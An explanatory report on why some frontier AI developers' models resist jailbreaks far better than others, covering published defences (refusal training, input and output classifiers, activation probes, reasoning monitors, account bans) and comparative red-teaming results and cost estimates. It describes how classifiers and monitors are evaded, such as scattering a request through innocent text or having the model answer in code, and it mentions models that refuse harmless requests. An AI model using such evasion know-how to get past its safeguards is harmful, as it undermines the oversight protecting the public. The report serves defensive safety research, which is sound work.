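# Why some frontier AI developers resist jailbreaks much better than others

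## What jailbreaks are and which defences are publicly known

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers worry most about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) threats. Safeguards are the measures a developer puts in and around a model to prevent misuse.

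Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, have published much about how they build safeguards, but their models differ enormously in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI attacked the flagship models of four companies with the same techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold.

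Jailbreaks need not be sophisticated. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave compared many of the most effective ones to "social engineering a rather credulous individual". Other jailbreaks disguise a request so that a filter does not recognise it. Few of these tricks work alone against current models, so attackers combine them.

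### Why a reusable jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

Making a chemical weapon or a dangerous pathogen takes many steps, and someone without training cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, argues that a model gives such a person serious help only if its answers are reliable and specific and cover nearly all the questions the project raises. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It meets those conditions by in effect turning a guarded model into an unguarded one. In FAR.AI's test, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber.

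The paper's appendix includes a simple calculation of how less detailed answers reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A fully detailed answer gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed one gives 50%. With an unguarded model, the attacker finishes with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. Another attacker gets full answers on only 60% of steps, a rate that Sharma and colleagues base on the best performer in their test, and half-detailed answers on the other 20 or so. Each half-detailed answer divides the chance of success by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so 20 of them divide it by 1.9^20, or roughly 380,000.

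The paper presents that figure only as an illustration. It isn't a realistic estimate, because real steps depend on one another and a novice whose attempt fails can ask again. But gaps in the help still compound over a long project, which is why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks even though a single answer can sometimes do harm.

A model's protection depends partly on its developer's frontier safety policy, the published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under its policy, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models "High" for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards in those areas (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

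### Training the model itself

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It takes place after the model has learned from a large body of text, and in its basic form it uses examples of which requests to answer and which to refuse. It works well on plain requests. Gleave said that, without a jailbreak, the models in FAR.AI's test refused essentially all the questions that openly stated a harmful purpose.

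Refusal training gave little protection against deliberate attacks in tests by Sharma and colleagues. They replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming, in which invited testers try to break a system. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the refusal-trained version to about 14%. Both figures are low because many testers had altered the question to get it through. On a separate set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against the refusal-trained model. Training on attacks that had worked did not reliably solve the problem, because what the model learned often failed to carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. Very long conversations cause a similar problem because they are very different from the short exchanges that make up most training, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially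 with length.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an attempt to teach a model the safety policy itself as well as examples of how to respond. The method starts with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Engineers add the relevant policy to the model's instructions and collect the resulting reasoning and answers. They then delete the policy from those records and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, the model goes through reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which a second model with access to the policy scores its answers. OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

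However, a model can reason about a policy and still not act on it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a study of poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of them correctly identified harmful prompts and leaned towards refusal through most of their reasoning, but this leaning dropped sharply just before the answer began.

Judging the user's intent is also a weak point. Much technical knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the model has little but the user's wording to go on. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports giving OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same pyrotechnic data. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

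Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. Each training answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a safe answer gets a higher reward if it offers general information or a useful alternative. In a controlled comparison, the method made a model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about as safe on malicious ones. But the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the comparison provides little evidence about determined attackers.

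The most recent defence is training against an automated attacker. OpenAI noted that earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that did not work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for breaking other models, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting and still completing their task, so each side faces harder opposition as the other improves. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose flagship version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

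GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which planted text tries to override the instructions a model should be following. Refusing a user who wants help with a weapon is a different task, so that number need not mean better resistance to jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks without outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls those results directional, but they show no sign of a comparable improvement.

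### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs, reasoning or outputs and blocks harmful ones. An attacker who has jailbroken the main model must still get the text past the classifier.

Anthropic's version starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of household chemicals. A language model without safety training generates questions and answers on all these topics. Developers then translate, rephrase and disguise the examples the way known jailbreaks do, and train the classifiers on the result. The input classifier scores the user's message. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score crosses a threshold.

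The replayed attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the refusal-trained model, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also offered bounties of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and none found a method that drew out answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This prototype refused far too many harmless requests (over-refusal), a problem that later versions sharply reduced.

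Further testing showed that the two classifiers could miss some attacks because each saw only one side of the exchange. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent material, and others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only beside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old arrangement and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. With only two cases, the ratio is uncertain, but an improvement makes sense given how the attacks worked.

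A more general weakness is that classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, so a capable model may decode a disguised request that the classifier misses. Software faults also matter. One apparent success in Anthropic's first bounty programme came from an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can screen it too. An attacker may persuade a model to encode its answer, but the reasoning usually stays in plain language. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that even after a successful jailbreak "it's really hard to get it to shut up" about the harmful thing it is going to do. If he could have only one layer of defence, he would choose a monitor on both reasoning and output. Timm and colleagues suggest that such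 monitoring is strong because developers don't need to train hidden reasoning to follow users' stylistic instructions, as they must with answers.

The method depends on the model reasoning at length in readable words. A model that reasoned in internal numerical states would give the monitor little to read. At a FAR.AI workshop, even a proposal that developers notify one another before training such a model met resistance, because companies feared leaking intellectual property.

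### Probes, and why layers can fail together

A probe is a small detector that needs little compute and reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In its simplest form it calculates p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that a single spike would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

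The probe uses activations the main model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute, and it can pick up meaning that a smaller text classifier would miss. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, close to the rate for a much larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Most developers now aim for a layered defence, in which an attack must get past several safeguards to succeed. Adding a safeguard helps more if it misses different attacks from the others. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in 100 still does when they miss the same attacks.

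Gleave worries that an attack could defeat a probe and the model's own refusals at once by distorting the activations that both rely on. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than using two classifiers, which required more compute.

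The two positions are compatible. Text classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, while a probe misses what the model it is attached to misses. A developer gains more from combining defences that use different information than from adding filters of one kind, so Gleave prefers a few strong defences to many weak ones.

In Anthropic's production system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage version, without the probe, had also survived its bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme broke it with automated tools and considerable effort, so a clean bounty result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI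 also uses two stages, but its first screens for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts.

### Bans and rapid repairs

The layers described so far check one conversation at a time. Developing a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, so monitoring an account across conversations can catch an attacker whose individual messages look harmless. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and developers can ban the accounts responsible.

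Account bans are less effective because new accounts are cheap. Anthropic bars users based in China, yet Gleave said that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, thanks to resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest model, which would make each ban expensive for the user without requiring proof of identity.

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its outer safeguards. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but a classifier or probe is small enough to update quickly with examples of the new attack. Sharma and colleagues list this "rapid response" among the defences that should accompany their classifiers, and OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. This repair can't start until somebody notices the jailbreak, so an attacker who uses it sparingly may keep it for some time, while one who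 uses it at scale is likely to lose it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All this assumes that the developer hosts the model on its own servers, where every request can pass through classifiers, probes and account checks. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without these outer layers and alter it to remove its refusals. FAR.AI has tested every frontier open-weight release and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The main defences left for open-weight models are those applied during training, such as filtering dangerous material out of the text from which the model first learns. The four companies in FAR.AI's July comparison all host their flagship models, so differences in openness cannot explain the gap between them.

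### What is published and what stays private

Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet FAR.AI's minimum standard with publicly described methods that several companies already use. The designs of these methods are public, but not the materials needed to make them work well.

| Area | Published | Mostly private |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and probes | Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic): system designs, training formulas, an example constitution, prompt templates, practical tips | Production training data, live thresholds, some details withheld for security |
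| Refusal training | OpenAI on deliberative alignment and Yuan and colleagues on safe completions: training stages and the reward rule | Full training datasets and code |
| Automated attackers | OpenAI on GPT-Red: the self-play method and results | The attacker model itself |
| Account monitoring | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5: sections on enforcement and trust-based access | Operating details |

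There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A list of biology questions that no model should answer could point a malicious reader towards dangerous experiments, and export rules may complicate sending CBRNE material abroad. Training code often depends on one company's internal systems. But Gleave thinks little prevents developers in the same country from privately sharing datasets, or at least the methods for generating them. He thinks they don't mainly because they have weak incentives to share.

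The details that developers keep private affect how well a classifier works. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, and that a vague list of permitted topics leads it to block harmless questions. A competitor with a frontier model can generate its own examples and tune its own thresholds, but this takes work, and the competitor then needs outsiders to attack the result. Gleave estimates that developers need to start about a year before a production model will depend on the safeguards.

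## How much robustness differs between developers

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard gives the clearest evidence that robustness differs between developers, because its testers ran the same attacks against every model and published their method. Other organisations have used different models, attacks and definitions of success. Most of their results also show a gap, but its size and the ranking of the companies vary.

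### How FAR.AI ran the comparison

Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They tested Gemini and three older models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) in the week of 29 June 2026, and the other three flagships in the week of 13 July.

The attacks were meant to get models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are simpler and openly harmful.

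The testers first checked how the models handled these requests without a jailbreak. When asked only to label each of the 360 requests as harmful or safe, Grok 4.5 labelled one safe, while the other models labelled every request harmful or blocked it. The testers then put each request to each model ten times. Claude never complied, GPT and Gemini each answered one request, and Grok answered 15. Anthropic's system blocked all these requests before Claude began to answer, while the other companies relied on the model itself for many refusals. The systems could therefore identify what they were supposed to refuse, and the large differences between them appeared only under attack.

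FAR.AI assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its text or add a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the testers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any one model.

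Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests and four models would still have taken more than two million trials. The testers therefore filtered the attacks in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain, and had to work on at least four to continue in that domain.
2. It then faced 24 different requests from the domain, and had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

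GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the question, and how many dangerous details it contained from a list prepared in advance. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

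Sampling error doesn't explain the order of the two weaker models either. With 1,000 random attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks for Grok and from about 11 to 28 for Gemini.

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but both sets worked best on largely the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations that involved weaker models, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed. If so, Google and SpaceXAI could have found most of these weak points by running a similar inexpensive search before release.

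### How FAR.AI calculated the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline costs are averages, calculated by dividing what the testers spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

An average of this kind has two problems. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 60 variants of one trick are not 60 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend by working through the attacks in random order until one proved universal. In simplified notation, their formula is:

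cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × r

Here c is the average price of one request to the model. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. A share s of attacks passes this screen, and the attacker tests each of these on 103 requests in total to confirm that it is reliable. The average chance that an attack passes both steps is w, so the attacker expects to try 1/w attacks to find one that passes. The factor r corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks share no distinctive techniques, and rises as they share more.

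The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker accepts a 5% risk of approving an attack that really works only 75% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time. The number of requests needed is then:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a request costs 10 cents, one attack in ten survives the screen, one in 50 passes both steps, and overlap between attacks raises the cost by half. The attacker expects to use 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack and to try 50 attacks. The expected cost is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $131.

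With the real data, the median cost across the five domains was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. For an attacker who skips the screen and runs every attack on 103 requests, the median rose to $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Expected cost with screening (median) | Expected cost without screening (median) |
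|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 | $925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The formula doesn't work for Claude and GPT because, with no universal jailbreaks found, w is zero and the cost is infinite. FAR.AI used a statistical lower bound instead. If a share p of all attacks is universal, the chance of seeing none in n random attacks is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are universal, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI put the corresponding cost at $14,200.

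This bound applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. It also depends on the size of the test. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised the bound about tenfold with no change in the models.

The paper also gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the testers found nothing, with or without screening. By the formula, the bound should vary with each model's price and be far lower for an attacker who drops most attacks after eight requests instead of 103. The figure is therefore best read as a rough common limit on what the test could detect, and it can't show whether Claude or GPT is more robust.

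The claim of a hundredfold gap is less certain than the ranking. By the simple averages, Claude and GPT cost at least 245 times as much to break as Grok and 51 times as much as Gemini. With screening, the ratios are 87 for Grok and 36 for Gemini, and without screening they are 15 and 4. But under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

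The choice of method matters even more when comparing domains within a single model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in cyber at $24, the lowest of Grok's domains. Under the formula with screening, cyber costs $206, more than any other domain in which the testers broke Grok. All these figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real criminal would pay.

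### What skilled human testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures robustness by how long its staff take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Two models released six months apart differed more. The first took about 10 minutes, because a public attack the team already knew worked on it, and the second took over seven hours.

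Davies did not name the models and called time a "pretty rough metric". The tenfold difference between providers still matters, because these testers could adapt their attacks to each model and FAR.AI's toolkit could not. The Institute had also broken every model it had tried, including the best defended, so strong safeguards had made attacks harder but not impossible.

The Institute and the AI security company Gray Swan used data from a public attack competition to test whether more intelligent models are more robust. Scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

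The range is even wider outside FAR.AI's four companies. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, an earlier academic comparison, reports that attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% against a small model from the French company Mistral. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the leaderboard's harmful requests.

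### Whether the July ranking still holds

All four companies have released newer models since July. For Google and OpenAI, the most direct recent comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 covered 54 models in its tests on chemical and biological weapons. It reports the chance that a single attempt, in one message or over several, gets past the safeguards:

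| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon was still easier to break than OpenAI's models, so the two developers rank in the same order as in July. The gap looks much smaller, at roughly two to four times, but Gray Swan and FAR.AI measure different things. In Gray Swan's test, a successful attempt produces one harmful answer and doesn't have to use a reusable method.

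Small differences in the success rate per attempt also add up when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 1 − (1 − p)^20. For chemical weapons, that would be 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the contest of 16–27 November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. About three-quarters of participants never broke any model.

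Newer Grok models seem to have improved, at least on easier tests. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, scores how well models resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections (higher is better). In July, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. In a later edition of the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 came third with 93.31. Six of the top ten models were versions of Claude, and none was a version of Gemini.

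Grok has also done well in a test by the biology software company LatchBio. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was better than any other model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks, and that it still completed routine biological work. But LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, while other companies' models relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. Refusal training alone did poorly in Anthropic's experiments, so Grok may not do as well against a determined attacker.

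The July ranking may therefore be out of date for Grok. Neither F5 Labs nor LatchBio tested for universal jailbreaks of the kind FAR.AI counted, so their results don't show whether Grok 4.7 would withstand the attacks that broke Grok 4.5.

The newest ranking combines resistance with usefulness. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of its own, which applies common attack techniques. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but models also earn credit for answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

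This makes the index useful to customers but harder to read as a measure of robustness. A well-defended model that often refuses harmless requests can rank below a weaker one that rarely does. Scale Labs' FORTRESS, one of the four public tests, avoids this problem by scoring harmful answers and needless refusals separately.

### Why the tests disagree

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, jailbroke all four companies' chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators obtained plans for mass-casualty bombings from two chatbots and for attacks on the electrical grid from the other two, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but investigators got around these measures with common techniques.

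This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT withstood every attack, because the tests differed. GAO's investigators needed only one workable plan, while FAR.AI required a method that worked on 54 of 72 requests. GAO's investigators could also adjust their approach as they went, and they tested earlier versions of the models. One of their two scenarios, a physical attack on the grid with a drone or firearms, is largely outside the domains FAR.AI tested.

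GAO's results can't confirm or refute the July ranking either, because GAO concealed which chatbot was which and tested each one on only one of the two scenarios, chosen at random. The results do show that no company's chatbot was safe from a patient user with common techniques.

Commercial rankings sometimes contradict one another. 0DIN, which tests models against exploits that researchers have validated, lists GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable model, with 36% of 1,385 attacks succeeding. Grok 4.20 is second at 34%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is much lower at 18%. F5 Labs, however, ranks GPT-5.4 as the fourth most resistant.

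0DIN's own lists also differ from one another. Its ranking of the most jailbroken model families over six months puts Grok first and GPT only fifth. The number of attacks varied between models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash facing 1,683. A developer that has patched widely known attacks could do well on F5 Labs' test but still be vulnerable to the newer exploits in 0DIN's collection.

**Fixed and adaptive attacks.** FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change after each response from the model, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard may therefore overstate how well Claude and GPT would resist a skilled and persistent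 attacker.

Test conditions can change a model's score, so after testing 15 models, Cisco proposed that developers report attack success under paired test conditions. It suggested a manual review of any model whose two results differ by more than 15 percentage points.

Companies' safeguards are much stronger on some subjects than on others. In the UK Institute's tests, testers took about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. A ranking of developers therefore depends partly on which requests are tested. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports that results also vary with the language of the request, whether it involves text or images, and the evaluation method.

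**Reasoning settings.** Users can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and longer reasoning generally makes it harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI ran Gemini and Grok at their highest setting throughout. It ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium in the first stage, and planned to use high only for attacks that succeeded at medium. The lower setting should have made these two models easier to jailbreak, so it can't explain why they did better. Reasoning settings can still affect comparisons between leaderboards, since two organisations may test the same model at different settings.

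**Scoring errors.** FAR.AI's red team checked 600 automatically scored answers by hand, and the disagreements got a second, blind review. The scorer had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so FAR.AI has probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

In biology, the scorer missed a third of real successes, so an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses must have been somewhat uneven, because FAR.AI did find universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But its failure to find any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of their robustness than it appears.

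Scoring errors probably don't explain the gap between companies. The scorer missed successes at nearly the same rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The team also checked 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after the second review. These were not the flagships in the final comparison, but if the scorer had missed many successes against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, some should have turned up in this check.

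Developers can change a model's safeguards after its release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

F5 Labs' score for Claude Sonnet 5 also rose by about five points after July. Only 1.5 points separate the models in third to ninth place on its later list, so their order means little.

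**Accuracy of the answers.** A jailbroken model may give detailed instructions that are wrong. FAR.AI's human reviewers, who were not experts in weapons or biology, judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct. The automated scorer checked answers against a list of dangerous details from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so an answer could match the list and still contain that model's mistakes.

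Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and a more recent study in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable. If the recent study is right, accounting for accuracy is unlikely to change the ranking much. But the $58 for Grok is only the cost of a method for getting detailed answers, some of which may be wrong. GAO tested far fewer requests but did check the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

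There is no agreed scale yet for how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one modelled on the ratings that security teams give software flaws. The proposed scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's 75% bar covers only how widely a jailbreak works.

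## The view that developers set different priorities

FAR.AI's explanation for the gap is that some developers decided to build strong safeguards and others put their effort elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". This implies both that developers with weaker safeguards could have stopped the attacks that broke their models and that they didn't because they put other work first. There is fairly strong evidence that they could have stopped the attacks, but much less evidence about why they didn't.

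### The argument from known attacks

FAR.AI's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The attacks are old. An ordinary web search turns up some of their building blocks in about fifteen minutes.
2. Every weakness belongs to a known class of attack, and each class already has a defence.
3. Competitors run these defences in their products, so the defences work outside the laboratory.
4. Any frontier developer has the skill to build something similar. If its model still falls to old attacks, the developer chose to work on other things.

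Timm and colleagues built a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" on this reasoning. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks it lists reliably gets usable help with CBRNE threats or cyberattacks. Working out how much security is enough would take detailed study of possible attackers, whereas to meet a minimum, a developer only has to match what its competitors already do. Timm and colleagues also argue that a weakness that a cheap automated search can find is easy to repair, because the developer can use the same search to produce thousands or even millions of examples for improving its safeguards.

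Developers tend to quickly patch the exact jailbreak prompts that circulate most widely, so FAR.AI had to adapt public jailbreaks instead of copying them. DeepSeek is an exception, since an unaltered jailbreak written for its old model also worked on its new one. Even when developers block a prompt, the underlying technique remains available, and the techniques still worked on Gemini and Grok.

Gleave's change of mind gives some support to the technical half of the claim. He has worked for a decade on adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them, and for most of that time he doubted that anyone would solve the problem. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to have the advantage on one narrower task, stopping a model from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many messages. To succeed, an attacker has to keep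 the model helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it.

Developers might be unable to stop every jailbreak even if they tried. Gleave thinks a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with a few weeks of work. FAR.AI's earlier update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution. That is compatible with the slogan only if the slogan applies to the common, fixed attacks on the leaderboard.

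The last step of this argument is the weakest. Two companies' success shows that strong safeguards are possible, but building them may not have been equally easy for everyone. Timm and colleagues themselves credit the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and say that security takes enough investment and time. A developer that was working hard in July 2026 could still have failed the test because it had chosen, a year or more earlier, not to start then.

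### Whether smarter models protect themselves

Davies recalled that when he entered the field, some people expected a smart enough model to understand what the user was up to and refuse. If robustness did come automatically with intelligence, developers' priorities would matter much less.

Davies tested this idea by plotting each model's GPQA score against its robustness in the Gray Swan competition, where people attacked models in a range of situations. More capable models tended to be more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

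In a straight-line fit, an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a model's GPQA score to predict its robustness reduces the typical error only to √(1 − 0.097), or about 95%, of what it would be without the score.

Effort doesn't necessarily explain the other 90% of the variation. Chance, differences between the attack situations, and flaws in GPQA would also lower R², and Davies acknowledged that GPQA is an imperfect measure. If the models in the competition had similar GPQA scores, R² could be low even if intelligence mattered a great deal over a wider range of scores. The weak correlation therefore counts against intelligence as the explanation, but it doesn't measure effort.

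Davies's more direct evidence that effort matters is that, of the two models released six months apart, one took forty times as long to break as the other. The trend in the competition data was far too shallow to explain that gap. He attributed it to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training for robustness. He is well placed to judge, because his team has spent two years attacking most frontier developers' models and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on fixes. But he gave no figures for money or staff, and a company's investment depends on what it can afford as well as on its priorities.

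### The same jailbreak, rated differently

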